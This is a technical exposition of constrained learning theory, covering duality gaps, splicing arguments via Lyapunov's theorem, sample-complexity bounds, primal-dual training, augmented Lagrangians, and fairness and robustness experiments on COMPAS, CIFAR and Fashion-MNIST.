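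Suppose first that all data sit at one point, so the classifier gives a single answer. Answer $a$ violates the constraint, so the best choice is $b$ and the constrained value is 1. The Lagrangian equals $\nu/2$ for $a$ and $1-\nu/2$ for $b$. The smaller of the two is highest at $\nu=1$, where both equal 1/2. The dual value is therefore 1/2, which leaves a duality gap of 1/2.

If the inputs are instead spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, a classifier can answer $a$ on the left half and $b$ on the right half, which gives an average cost of 1/2 and an average constraint risk of exactly 1/2. The dual value is still 1/2, because minimising the Lagrangian at each input separately gives the same two numbers as before. The gap closes because the constrained value falls to the dual value.

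The gap shrinks gradually as the data spread out. With $N$ equally likely points and $N$ odd, the classifier has to answer $b$ on $(N+1)/2$ of them, and the gap is $1/(2N)$, which is 1/6 for three points and about 0.0005 for 1,001. For the gap to shrink, the class also has to contain a classifier that changes its answer somewhere in the middle. If it contained only the two constant classifiers, the gap would be 1/2 however the data were spread.

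### Non-atomic data and decomposable classes

The theorem makes these two requirements exact. Chamon and colleagues require the inputs belonging to each label to have a non-atomic distribution, meaning that every set of positive probability contains a subset whose probability is smaller but still positive. No single input then has positive probability. Every distribution with a density meets this condition. Digital images technically violate it because each colour value is one of 256 whole numbers, but the case of 1,001 points suggests that this does little harm when each input has a tiny probability.

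A class of functions is decomposable if it is closed under splicing. For any two members $\phi$ and $\phi'$ and any measurable region $Z$ of the input space, the class must also contain

$$\bar\phi(x)=\begin{cases}\phi(x), & x\in Z,\\ \phi'(x), & x\notin Z.\end{cases}$$

The set of all measurable functions is decomposable, and so are the spaces $L^p$. The set of continuous functions is not, because splicing two of them usually creates a jump at the edge of $Z$. According to Rahimi and colleagues, no family of functions described by finitely many numbers is decomposable either, which rules out networks of a fixed size. They also note that decomposable sets needn't be convex. For example, the functions that take only the values $a$ and $b$ form a decomposable set, but it isn't convex because averaging two of them can produce a value between $a$ and $b$.

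### Lyapunov's theorem and the splice

Lyapunov's convexity theorem concerns several quantities spread over the same space, none of them concentrated at a point. Each region of the space has a list of how much of each quantity it contains. The theorem is that the set of all such lists is convex. The empty region gives a list of zeros and the whole space gives the totals, so for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, some region contains exactly a fraction $\lambda$ of every quantity.

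With one quantity, we can find such a region by sliding a boundary across the space until the share is right. With two, a boundary that gives the right share of one may give the wrong share of the other. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, let the first quantity have density 1 and the second density $2x$. The left half contains half of the first quantity but only a quarter of the second. The middle half, from 1/4 to 3/4, contains half of both, since $(3/4)^2-(1/4)^2=1/2$. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that such a region exists for any finite number of quantities.

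Chamon and colleagues apply it to the losses of two predictors $\phi$ and $\phi'$. The quantities are the losses that each predictor accumulates over a region, counted separately for each label. With ten classes, one objective and one constraint, there are $2\times10\times2=40$ of them. The theorem supplies a region that contains the share $\lambda$ of all 40. Using $\phi$ inside this region and $\phi'$ outside it gives a spliced predictor $\phi_\lambda$ with

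$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(\phi_\lambda(x),y)\big]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(\phi(x),y)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(\phi'(x),y)\big]$$

for the objective ($i=0$) and every constraint ($i\ge1$) simultaneously. The shape of the losses doesn't matter here. At every input the spliced predictor gives an output that $\phi$ or $\phi'$ would also have given, so the argument never evaluates a loss at an output between the two.

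Choosing between the classifiers by a coin flip at each input would produce the same averages as splicing them. Earlier work on fair classification returned such randomised classifiers, and Rahimi and colleagues point out that splicing plays the same role there as randomisation. A spliced classifier has the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same input.

### From a convex set to a zero gap

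Suppose there is one constraint, with limit $c$. Let $\operatorname{Obj}(\phi)$ and $\operatorname{Con}(\phi)$ be the average objective and constraint losses of a predictor $\phi$, and let $\mathcal C$ be the set of points $(s,u)$ for which some predictor has $\operatorname{Con}(\phi)\le s$ and $\operatorname{Obj}(\phi)\le u$. If the predictor class is decomposable and the data are non-atomic, $\mathcal C$ is convex, because splicing two predictors can attain any point between theirs.

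Let $\tilde P$ be the best objective value under the limit. The point $(c,\tilde P)$ lies on the edge of $\mathcal C$, since otherwise some predictor would meet the limit with a lower objective. Through any edge point of a convex set one can draw a line that leaves the whole set on one side. This line can't slope upwards, because $\mathcal C$ extends without end upwards and to the right. It can't be vertical either if some predictor is strictly feasible, because that predictor lies to the left of $c$. The line therefore has a slope $-\nu$ with $\nu\ge0$, and every predictor lies on or above it:

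$$\operatorname{Obj}(\phi)+\nu\big(\operatorname{Con}(\phi)-c\big)\ \ge\ \tilde P\qquad\text{for every }\phi.$$

The left side is the Lagrangian. Its minimum over all predictors is at least $\tilde P$, so the dual value is also at least $\tilde P$. The dual value never exceeds the constrained value $\tilde P$, so the two are equal and the gap is zero. With several constraints, a plane replaces the line.

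This is how a rich class avoids the difficulty with models A, B and C. In a decomposable class, splices of A and C would fill the straight line between them, which B lay above. The argument requires the loss at each input to depend only on the model's output at that input. The clean loss meets this requirement, but the robust loss also depends on outputs at neighbouring inputs, so it needs a separate bound.

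### From functions to samples

The duality gap is zero for a problem over functions, which no computer can solve. Training instead fits a network with finitely many weights to a finite sample. Chamon and colleagues connect the two problems in steps, starting from the functional problem over the closed convex hull of the networks, which is the set of all weighted averages of networks and the limits of such averages.

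Replacing functions by networks costs something proportional to the approximation error $\alpha$. Let $M$ be the Lipschitz constant of the losses, so that changing an output by $\alpha$ changes a loss by at most $M\alpha$. Tighten the limit of the functional problem from $c$ to $c-M\alpha$ and take its optimum. If some network is within $\alpha$ of this function on average, the network's constraint value is at most $c$, and its objective exceeds that of the function by at most $M\alpha$. Writing $P^\star$ for the constrained value over networks and $\tilde P_{\text{tight}}$ for the tightened functional value, this gives

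$$P^\star\le\tilde P_{\text{tight}}+M\alpha.$$

The tightened problem also has no gap. If $\nu$ is its optimal multiplier, its value equals the smallest Lagrangian of the original functional problem at $\nu$, plus $\nu M\alpha$ for the tightening. The networks are a subset of the functions, so minimising over networks can only give a larger number, and the best dual value over networks, $D^\star$, is larger still or equal. Hence

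$$P^\star-(1+\nu)M\alpha\ \le\ D^\star\ \le\ P^\star.$$

Next come the samples. If every sample average is within $\zeta$ of the true average for all networks at once, the sample Lagrangian at a multiplier $\nu$ is within $(1+\nu)\zeta$ of the true one. The minima over networks then differ by no more than that, and the same holds for the best dual values. Let $\hat D^\star$ be the value of the empirical dual problem, and let $V$ be the largest sum of multipliers among the optimal solutions of the three dual problems involved. Adding the two errors gives the central bound:

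$$\big|P^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\ \le\ (1+V)\,(M\alpha+\zeta).$$

With $m$ constraints it holds with probability at least $1-(3m+2)p$, where $p$ is the failure probability of a single uniform-convergence statement.

Chamon and colleagues also state that some minimiser of the sample Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier has a true constraint value of at most $c+\zeta$. With one constraint, if every minimiser exceeded the limit on the sample, a slightly larger multiplier would raise the dual value, so the multiplier wouldn't be optimal. The result guarantees only that such a minimiser exists, and finding a feasible model is a separate problem.

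Chamon and colleagues use the true distribution until the problem involves only networks and multipliers, and only then introduce the sample. The empirical dual is also the dual of the problem with sample constraints, but comparing the two doesn't show that the gap is small. A sample consists of atoms, so Lyapunov's theorem doesn't apply, and in general we know only that the dual value is no larger. Introducing the sample earlier, while the problem is still over functions, fails too, because uniform convergence would then have to hold over the whole convex hull, which usually has infinite VC dimension.

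### The size of the bound

The bound would be useless if the multipliers could grow without limit as the sample changed. Strict feasibility prevents this. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and $B$, and some model meets every constraint with slack $\xi$. The Lagrangian of that model is at most $B-\xi V$ when the multipliers sum to $V$. The best dual value is at least its value at multipliers of zero, which isn't negative. So $0\le B-\xi V$, and

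$$V\le\frac{B}{\xi}.$$

The tightened problem requires a slightly stronger assumption, that some model has constraint values of at most $c-M\alpha-\xi$. Chamon and colleagues also assume slack on the sample. Rahimi and colleagues instead derive the sample slack from the population slack, but it is then only half as large. For losses between $-1$ and 1, a single constraint, a population slack of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, their formula gives about 9,600 examples.

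Now put numbers into the main bound. With $B=M=1$, $\alpha=0.01$, $\zeta=0.02$ and $\xi=0.05$, the multipliers sum to at most 20, and

$$(1+20)\,(0.01+0.02)=0.63.$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, that bound is hardly informative. Lowering it to 0.05 would require, for example, an approximation error of 0.001 and a sampling error of about 0.0014, which would take roughly 200 times as many examples. The actual multipliers may be much smaller than $B/\xi$. If they summed to 0.5, the original two errors would give a bound of 0.045, but one can't know their sum before solving the problem.

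Even a sampling error of 0.02 is generous. Chamon and colleagues give a formula for $\zeta$ in terms of the VC dimension $d$:

$$\zeta=B\sqrt{\frac1N\Big[1+\log\frac{4(2N)^d}{p}\Big]}.$$

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with $B=1$ and $p=0.01$, it gives 0.019 for a VC dimension of 1 and 0.15 for a VC dimension of 100. For VC dimensions above about 4,300, it exceeds 1 and is uninformative, and networks with millions of weights have VC dimensions far above that. Other measures of complexity can give smaller values, but the theorem doesn't supply one for such networks.

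The bound is therefore qualitative. It shows what makes the gap large, and that the gap vanishes if both errors go to zero while the slack stays fixed. Chamon and colleagues conclude from its form that scarce data are a reason to use a simpler class, as in ordinary learning, and also to loosen the limits. A looser limit tends to lower the multipliers, which amplify both errors.

### What the earlier result needed

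The 2020 theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro had an error of the same form, $(1+V)M\alpha$, but it required convex losses, a strongly convex objective and a convex class of functions. With convex losses, one can average the outputs of two predictors instead of splicing them. The averaged predictor's losses are at most the averages of the two predictors' losses, so the set $\mathcal C$ is again convex, with no condition on atoms. The losses must be convex in the model's output, not in its weights, so the theorem already allowed neural networks trained with cross-entropy-like losses. Plain cross-entropy isn't strongly convex in the scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. The 2021 theorem keeps the convex case as an alternative and drops strong convexity.

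Both papers also assume that the losses lie between 0 and $B$. A convex function that is bounded on the whole space is constant, so a non-constant convex loss can satisfy this assumption only if the outputs are confined to a bounded set. One could instead cap the cross-entropy at $B$, but the capped loss is no longer convex. The splicing argument still applies to the capped loss, so the non-convex theorem is relevant even when training with cross-entropy.

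The non-convex result is more obviously useful for requirements on rates, such as the share of people in a group whom a classifier labels positive. A rate jumps when an output crosses the decision threshold. The functional problem still has no duality gap, because Lyapunov's theorem requires only bounded losses. The bound for networks requires a finite Lipschitz constant, so it does not cover the jump. In an experiment on fair classification, Chamon and colleagues replaced the jump during training with a smooth S-shaped curve whose steepest slope was 2. A steeper curve approximates the rate more closely but increases $M$ in the bound.

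In regression the labels form a continuum, so counting losses label by label would require infinitely many quantities, for which Lyapunov's theorem can fail. Chamon and colleagues cut the range of labels into short intervals and treat each one as a class. This requires the extra assumption that the accumulated losses change uniformly little between neighbouring labels. Barthakur and Chamon proved the regression case without this assumption. Rahimi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by first averaging the loss at each input over the labels that may occur there. The quantities then no longer depend on the label, which reduces the 40 quantities in the ten-class example to 4.

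### A rich class and a limited one

Rahimi and colleagues identify the basic tension in the theory as that between zero duality gap, which requires a very rich class, and learning from a sample, which requires a limited one. A decomposable class contains functions of any complexity, because one can splice its members together repeatedly, so sample averages generally don't converge uniformly over it. Earlier papers used one limited class for both purposes, which introduces the fixed error $M\alpha$.

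Chamon and colleagues assume that for every function in the closed convex hull, some network lies within $\alpha$ of it on average. They also require the hull to be decomposable, so if it contains the constant functions 0 and 1, it also contains every function that equals 0 on one region and 1 elsewhere. Suppose we cut the input space into $k$ equally likely cells and colour each cell 0 or 1 by a coin flip. Any fixed model with outputs between 0 and 1 is on average 1/2 away from such a random pattern. For $\alpha$ to be 0.01, the class would need a model within 0.01 of each of the $2^k$ patterns, for every $k$. A class of limited complexity can't do this, so its $\alpha$ can't be much below 1/2.

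The universal approximation theorem, which Chamon and colleagues cite in support, doesn't help because it guarantees a large enough network for each continuous function and each accuracy, but not one network size that works for all functions.

The bound also holds under a weaker assumption. The derivation above used $\alpha$ only once, for the optimum of the tightened functional problem, so it is enough for some network to be close to that function. The 2025 paper by Barthakur and Chamon makes a similar assumption, that some model is within $\alpha$ of one optimal solution of the functional problem. This is far more plausible, because an optimal function may be simple even when the class containing it is not. In the example with answers $a$ and $b$, a classifier with a single threshold is optimal. Still, nobody can calculate $\alpha$ for a network trained on photographs without knowing the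 optimal function.

### Classes that grow with the sample

Rahimi and colleagues address this by using different classes for the two purposes. They pose the population problem over a large class built from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With the Gaussian kernel, each predictor is a weighted sum of bumps centred on inputs, or a limit of such sums. A norm measures the predictor's complexity and is larger for predictors that change more abruptly.

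This kernel class isn't decomposable, because its members are smooth, but it is dense in a decomposable space $L^p$, so it contains functions arbitrarily close to any function in $L^p$. A smooth function can approximate the jump from $a$ to $b$ by changing quickly within a narrow strip, and narrowing the strip makes the error arbitrarily small. Because the average losses vary continuously with the predictor, the smallest Lagrangian over the kernel class is the same as over $L^p$ at every multiplier. The duality gap is therefore also exactly zero for the kernel class, with no $\alpha$.

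On a sample of size $n$, the learner searches only among predictors whose norm is at most a radius $Q_n$. For the Gaussian kernel, the Rademacher complexity of this set is at most $Q_n/\sqrt n$. The radius must grow with $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$ so that this bound shrinks to zero. Rahimi and colleagues mostly use $Q_n=n^{1/4}$. With 10,000 examples, this gives a radius of 10 and a complexity bound of 0.1. With 100 million examples, the radius is 100 and the bound is 0.01.

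The distance between the constrained value and the empirical dual value now has three parts. The first, the population duality gap, is zero. The second, the error from restricting predictors to norm $Q_n$, vanishes as this radius grows. The third, the sampling error, vanishes because the radius grows slowly. More data therefore brings the empirical dual value arbitrarily close to the true constrained value. Their guarantee that the returned model also meets the constraints needs another assumption.

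If predictors of moderate norm come close enough to the smallest Lagrangian, the number of examples sufficient for an error of $\epsilon$ in the value grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error then multiplies this number by 16, compared with four in ordinary PAC learning. For losses between $-1$ and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, and a slack and an error of 0.05 each, one term of the explicit threshold is about $1.8\times10^{15}$ examples, even with an unspecified constant set to its smallest allowed value. This bound is also qualitative, and it concerns kernel predictors, so it doesn't remove the fixed error for a neural network whose size stays the same.

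The threshold also has to depend on the data distribution, and slack is only one reason. Rahimi and colleagues prove that the dependence remains even without constraints, because the kernel class has unlimited capacity. Suppose, for example, that the correct label in the random colouring is the cell's colour, and that there are a million cells and 10,000 examples. At least 99% of the cells contain no example, and on those any procedure is wrong half the time on average. Its average error is therefore at least 49.5%, even though the kernel class contains predictors that get almost every input right. The same happens for any fixed number of examples if there are enough cells, but for any single distribution, enough examples will suffice.

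### Constraints that must hold with equality

Some requirements fix a value instead of setting a limit. Under demographic parity, a definition of fairness, every group must receive positive answers at the same rate as the whole population. Barthakur and Chamon extend the duality bound to such requirements.

Rewriting an equality as inequalities doesn't work well. Requiring the squared average to be at most zero leaves no model with any slack, and an optimal multiplier may not exist. Allowing a tolerance on both sides of the target limits the slack to that tolerance. For losses up to 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 would make the bound $B/\xi$ at least 10,000, and it isn't clear in advance how a larger tolerance changes the solution.

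Splicing also works for equality constraints, because the losses of a spliced predictor are exactly the weighted averages of the two original predictors' losses. Averaging outputs under a convex loss guarantees only that the loss is at most the weighted average, which is not enough when a constraint requires an exact value. With splicing, the set of attainable values is convex for equalities too, so the functional problem again has no duality gap, provided the constraint values can move a little in every direction. Barthakur and Chamon assume that there is a radius $\xi>0$ such that the models can attain every combination of constraint values within $\xi$ of the target. This assumption replaces strict feasibility and keeps the multipliers bounded. The multipliers may now have either sign, because a deviation in either direction violates an equality.

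The step from functions to networks becomes harder. For an inequality, one tightens the limit first, and the approximating network then meets the original limit. An equality can't be tightened. A network close to the optimal function misses the target slightly, and one has to change its weights to correct this. With $M_\theta$ for how fast the output can change with the weights, the bound becomes, in simplified form,

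$$\big|P^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\le(1+V)(M\alpha+\zeta)+M\,M_\theta\,R(\alpha).$$

Here $R(\alpha)$ is the largest distance in weight space from a model that violates the constraints by at most $M\alpha$ to the nearest model that satisfies them. $R$ cannot decrease as $\alpha$ grows, because allowing larger violations can only add models, although Barthakur and Chamon call it a decreasing function. It can also be infinite unless the weights are bounded.

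The new term depends on how the weights parameterize the functions. For example, suppose the models have a constant output that must average zero, with $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$. If the output is the weight $\theta$, $R(\alpha)$ is 0.001. If the output is $\theta^3$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, the class contains the same functions, but $R(\alpha)$ is 0.1 and $M_\theta$ is 3. The new term is 0.3 instead of 0.001, though the output still needs to change by only 0.001. For a deep network, this term may well be the loosest part of the bound.

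In experiments, requiring exact equality worked about as well as a carefully chosen tolerance. Barthakur and Chamon required equal rates of positive answers across groups on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants' records used to predict reoffending. The differences between groups were about as small as with a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 left visibly larger differences. Exact equality and the 0.0001 tolerance also gave indistinguishable final multipliers, even though the bound $B/\xi$ would have allowed enormous multipliers at that tolerance.

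Another experiment used the multipliers to measure how hard each class was. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, Barthakur and Chamon required zero training loss on each class while keeping the weights small. Test accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. The final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the test errors of the classes. The training loss couldn't be used to identify the hard classes because it was meant to be zero for all of them. They suggest the correlation may arise because multipliers measure sensitivity, so a large one marks a class for which a slightly looser requirement would allow much smaller weights, but they leave open whether this accounts for the test errors.

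## From multipliers to a trained model

The bound on the duality gap compares the constrained value with the empirical dual value, but training a classifier requires network weights that meet the limit and perform well within it. The usual way to look for these weights is a primal-dual procedure, which alternates between training the model (the primal side) and adjusting the multipliers (the dual side).

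### Train, measure, adjust

Chamon and Ribeiro set out the procedure in 2020, and Chamon and colleagues kept it with small changes in 2021. Take the problem of minimising the robust loss with a limit $\rho$ on the clean loss. In each round, one first trains the network on the weighted sum

$$\widehat L(\theta,\nu)=\widehat{\operatorname{Rob}}(\theta)+\nu\big(\widehat{\operatorname{Clean}}(\theta)-\rho\big),$$

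where the hats mark sample averages and the multiplier $\nu$ stays fixed. One then measures the violation $s=\widehat{\operatorname{Clean}}(\theta)-\rho$ of the trained network and updates the multiplier by

$$\nu\leftarrow[\nu+\eta s]_+,$$

with $\eta$ now the step size for the multiplier. As in the small example with $\theta^2$, a violation raises the multiplier and slack lowers it, though never below zero. With several constraints, each has its own violation and its own multiplier.

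The outer problem, finding the best multiplier, is concave no matter how irregular the network's loss is. For one fixed model, the weighted sum is a straight line in $\nu$ whose slope is that model's violation. The dual function $g(\nu)$ is the minimum of these lines at each $\nu$, and a minimum of straight lines is always concave. For the models A, B and C, $g$ rises with slope 0.4 up to $\nu=1.5$ and falls with slope $-0.4$ after that.

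The violation can serve as the gradient of $g$ even if training is slightly inexact. Suppose training ends within $r$ of the smallest weighted sum. Then for any other multiplier $\nu'$,

$$g(\nu')\le\widehat L(\theta,\nu')=\widehat L(\theta,\nu)+(\nu'-\nu)s\le g(\nu)+r+(\nu'-\nu)s.$$

If $s$ is positive, no smaller multiplier can improve on $g(\nu)$ by more than $r$, so raising $\nu$ is correct up to an error of $r$.

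### The assumed training step

The training step is still a non-convex problem, so Chamon and Ribeiro assume an oracle that returns weights within $r$ of the global minimum for every multiplier. They support this assumption with evidence that gradient descent usually trains deep networks well. But nobody can measure $r$ for a real network, because that would require knowing the minimum.

A bad training step can stall the procedure. Suppose the multiplier is 0 and training returns A, with a weighted sum of 2.7, although C would give 1.5, so $r$ is 1.2. Since A has slack, the multiplier stays at 0 for as long as training keeps returning A. The procedure then appears to have converged, with a feasible model and a stable multiplier, even though B is also feasible and is more robust than A.

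The oracle also takes a lot of computation, since every update of the multiplier needs a complete training run. In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro, and later Chamon and colleagues, instead updated the multipliers once per epoch (one pass through the training data). They acknowledge in both papers that their convergence guarantees no longer hold for this version.

### What the convergence theorems give

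One theorem of Chamon and colleagues concerns the last model together with the last multiplier. The proof tracks the squared distance from the current multipliers to the nearest optimal ones. With $m$ constraints, losses between 0 and $B$, and $\hat D^\star$ for the best dual value, one update changes this squared distance by at most

$$2\eta\big[g(\nu)-\hat D^\star+r\big]+\eta^2mB^2.$$

As long as $g(\nu)$ is well below $\hat D^\star$, the bracket is negative and the distance shrinks. It can't shrink forever, so after a limited number of rounds the dual value must be close to the best one. Together with the duality-gap bound, this gives

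$$\big|P^\star-\widehat L(\theta,\nu)\big|\le r+(2+V)(M\alpha+\zeta).$$

With $B=M=1$, $\alpha=0.01$, $\zeta=0.02$, one constraint and an optimal multiplier of 1.5, the right side is about $r+0.105$. The largest step size the theorem allows is then 0.04, and the theorem prescribes 2,814 rounds, each a full training run. The theorem states the bound for the last round, but the proof shows only that it holds at some round up to the last.

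The bound applies to the weighted sum, not to each of its parts separately. In the three-model class with a step size of 1, the multiplier rises from 0 to 1.6 in increments of 0.4, then alternates between 1.2 and 1.6. At a multiplier of 1.2, the trained model is C. Its weighted sum of 1.98 is close to the best dual value of 2.1, but its clean loss is 1.2, far above the limit of 0.8.

Chamon and colleagues do guarantee optimality and feasibility together for a randomised model, which picks one of the networks from the training history uniformly at random. The feasibility half has a short proof. Each update leaves the multiplier at least as large as $\nu+\eta s$. Starting from zero, the multiplier after $K$ rounds is therefore at least $\eta$ times the sum of all violations, so

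$$\text{average violation}\le\frac{\nu_K}{\eta K}.$$

Strict feasibility keeps the multiplier bounded, so the average violation is at most of order $1/K$ on the sample and at most $\zeta$ larger on new data. These bounds hold without a rich model class or spread-out data. The upper bound on the expected objective, $P^\star+r+(2+V)(M\alpha+\zeta)$, requires the conditions of the duality theorem.

For the alternating run above, the average violation after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.0016. The randomised model is C about half the time and A the rest, so its average robust loss is about 2.1, lower than B's 2.5. But the guarantee holds only on average over the draws. Someone who draws one network and deploys it has about an even chance of deploying C. To get the average behaviour, one has to keep every network and draw again for each prediction.

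### Primal recovery

Primal recovery means using the solution of a dual problem to get a model that meets the constraints. It was easy in the $\theta^2$ example because the best multiplier had a single minimiser. In other convex problems, averaging the successive solutions works. However, averaging the weights of two networks generally produces a network whose losses are largely unrelated to those of the original two.

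In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro argued that a minimiser at the optimal multiplier must meet the constraints on the sample, because otherwise raising the multiplier would drive the dual value to infinity. This would be true if the model stayed fixed as the multiplier rose, but the dual function minimises over models again at every multiplier. C violates the limit, so its line rises forever, but past $\nu=1.5$ the minimiser is A and the dual value falls.

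The 2021 paper's weaker claim, that at least one minimiser is feasible, holds with one constraint but can fail with two. Suppose three models have objective values 1, 1 and 2. The first exceeds one limit by 1 and is 1 below the other, the second does the reverse, and the third is 1 below both. The weighted sums of the first two models always average 1, so the dual value can't exceed 1, and multipliers of zero attain it. The minimisers at those multipliers are the first two models, and each breaks a constraint. The published proof doesn't account for this case because it replaces negative violations with zero before averaging them, so one model's slack can't cancel the other's violation.

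A limit on the clean loss is a single constraint, so the existence claim holds for robust learning. But it is of little help in training, because both A and C minimise the weighted sum at $\nu=1.5$ and the training step does not favour A.

### When every minimiser is nearly feasible

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, looked for conditions under which the choice of minimiser doesn't matter. They trained a classifier on COMPAS with limits on how much altering a defendant's recorded gender or race may change its output. After accuracy settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of iterations, and at least one was violated in 85%. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually give an infeasible model.

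The theorem compares the network with the solution of the problem over functions. It assumes that the losses are smooth and convex in the model's output and that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. The Lagrangian then has a single minimiser over functions for each multiplier. This makes the dual function differentiable, and the minimiser at the optimal multiplier solves the constrained problem.

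Networks inherit this approximately. If some network lies within $\alpha$ of every function in the class, the trained network's Lagrangian is at most $(1+V)M\alpha$ above the smallest value over functions. A strongly convex function can't be that close to its minimum far from its minimiser, so the network must be near the best function, and its constraint value near that function's. The optimal multipliers of the two problems also differ, which adds a second term. For one constraint, the total difference in constraint value is at most

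$$M\big[1+H(1+V)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2M\alpha(1+V)}{\mu}}.$$

Here $\mu$ measures the curvature of the objective, and $H \ge 1$ grows as the problem becomes worse conditioned. The theorem also assumes that a stronger form of strict feasibility holds and that, at the optimum, no combination of the constraints is insensitive to small changes in the function.

The square root makes the bound weak. Even with $M=\mu=H=1$, a multiplier of 0.5 and an approximation error of $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is 0.43, and $\alpha$ must fall to 0.0001 to reduce it to 0.043. A small $\alpha$ is at least possible, though, because the function class here only has to be convex, not decomposable. Elenter and colleagues work with true averages and leave sampling error to later research. They also extend the bound to the round with the highest dual value, adding terms for the step size and the training error $r$.

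In their experiment, the last network and the randomised model had similar accuracy and similar constraint violations, so the frequent failures were mostly small. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as they made the model class richer. A richer class therefore both reduces approximation error and makes the output of the dual procedure more reliable.

### The closure-realization gap

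Rahimi and colleagues drop the convexity assumption. At a kink of the dual function, its slopes are averages of the constraint violations of the minimisers at that multiplier. At an optimal multiplier, one of these slopes is compatible with the constraints, but there may be no single minimiser with those violations. They measure this mismatch with the closure-realization gap, which is the largest distance from any of the slopes to the violations of the nearest minimiser.

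In the three-model class, the minimisers at $\nu=1.5$ have violations of $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and the slopes of the dual function there are all the values from $-0.4$ to $0.4$. The slope 0 is 0.4 away from both violations, so the gap is 0.4. If the dual function is differentiable at the optimal multiplier, it has only one slope there, so every minimiser has the same violations and the gap is zero.

The gap can also be zero where the dual function has a kink. In the earlier example with answers $a$ and $b$, the dual function peaks at a kink at $\nu=1$, and a class that contains every splice of the two answers has a minimiser for each slope there. Training might still return the classifier that always answers $a$, which also minimises the weighted sum but exceeds the limit by 1/2. The learner that Rahimi and colleagues analyse avoids this by choosing a minimiser whose violations match a suitable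 slope. Ordinary training makes no such choice, so differentiability is the more useful condition in practice.

The theorem shows that, as the sample grows, the chosen predictor's constraint violation is at most the gap plus an arbitrarily small amount. The predictor's objective exceeds $P^\star$ by at most $4B/\xi$ times the gap, plus an arbitrarily small amount. With $B=1$ and a slack of $\xi=0.05$, that factor is 80, so the bound on the objective is informative only if the gap is close to zero. If the gap is exactly zero, the result is full PACC learning with no fixed error.

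The theorem assumes non-atomic data, bounded Lipschitz losses, strict feasibility and the growing kernel classes of the duality result. It also needs a recovery condition, which has two parts. First, the true Lagrangian must have a minimiser at each optimal multiplier. Second, minimisers on the sample must come arbitrarily close to every such minimiser as data accumulate. Rahimi and colleagues call this condition "the only one a reader is entitled to be suspicious of". They prove that, when the gap is zero, the first part already implies that nearly feasible and nearly optimal predictors exist. Their general test for the second part applies only when the gap is zero.

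One case with a positive gap has been verified by hand. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its gap is 1/4, and a learner that picks the wrong minimiser violates the constraint by exactly 1/4 in the limit. These results all concern kernel predictors, and nobody has computed the gap for a neural network.

### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian changes the weighted sum itself. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, brought this older method from non-convex optimisation into the theory of constrained learning. It replaces the term $\nu s$ by

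$$\begin{cases}\nu s+\omega s^2, & s\ge-\nu/(2\omega),\\[2pt] -\nu^2/(4\omega), & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\omega>0$ is a penalty weight. Large violations now cost more than in proportion, and slack beyond a certain point earns nothing further. This is what the three-model class needs. With $\nu=1.5$ and $\omega=5$, the sums are:

| Model | Violation | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
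|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 2.10 | 2.59 |
| B | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.10 | 2.90 |

B is now the only minimiser, and the lower bound equals the true value of 2.5.

Boero and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if the losses are continuous, the objective is bounded below and the set of nearly feasible, nearly optimal weights is closed and bounded. They need neither spread-out data nor a rich class. For a solution of the sample problem, which is also a minimiser of the augmented sum at the optimal $\nu$ and $\omega$, they bound the distance of the objective from $P^\star$ by

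$$(2+V)\zeta+\omega m\zeta^2,$$

and the violation on new data by $\zeta$. There is no fixed error, so they conclude that these problems are PACC learnable, not only near-PACC learnable. They also prove that the successive models become feasible and optimal, without randomisation, if the multipliers stay bounded, the penalty weight keeps a margin above what the dual problem needs, and the training error goes to zero.

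These results need stronger assumptions about the network. For finite optimal values of $\nu$ and $\omega$, the losses must be twice differentiable in the weights, which rules out ReLU units. The Lagrangian must also curve strictly upward in every direction that leaves the active constraints unchanged. A network with more weights than outputs on the training set usually violates this condition, because its weights can change continuously without changing any output. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights but only 500,000 outputs on the CIFAR-10 training set. Rahimi and colleagues also consider the second-order conditions restrictive, and add that the penalty weight is hard to tune and can make the problem ill-conditioned.

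The penalty weight may also have to be very large. If the class contains only A and C, and C has a clean loss of 0.8001, excluding C requires a penalty weight of 120 million. The term $\omega\zeta^2$ is then small only if the sampling error is well below 0.0001. This is the two-model case in which no fixed number of examples is enough for every data distribution, even with the augmented Lagrangian.

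In practice the method seems to help. Boero and colleagues repeated the COMPAS task with the same settings for both Lagrangians. With the augmented one, the multipliers oscillated less, and the share of the last model's predictions that changed with the recorded gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. The randomised version of the ordinary method did about as well, but it requires storing many networks. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies an augmented Lagrangian to language models, with one constraint per training example, and also finds that it outperforms the ordinary one.

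### The first experiments on robustness

The early robustness experiments used the reverse problem, which limits the loss over attacked images. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. After ordinary training, it classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, but none under a PGD attack with $\varepsilon=0.04$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The attack took 50 steps and kept the worst of 10 restarts.

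Constrained training used a much weaker attack of five steps without restarts. Training with larger perturbations made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, and accuracy still dropped abruptly once the attack grew strong enough. Drawing $\varepsilon$ from a distribution during training made the decline more gradual. It also improved accuracy under attack but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

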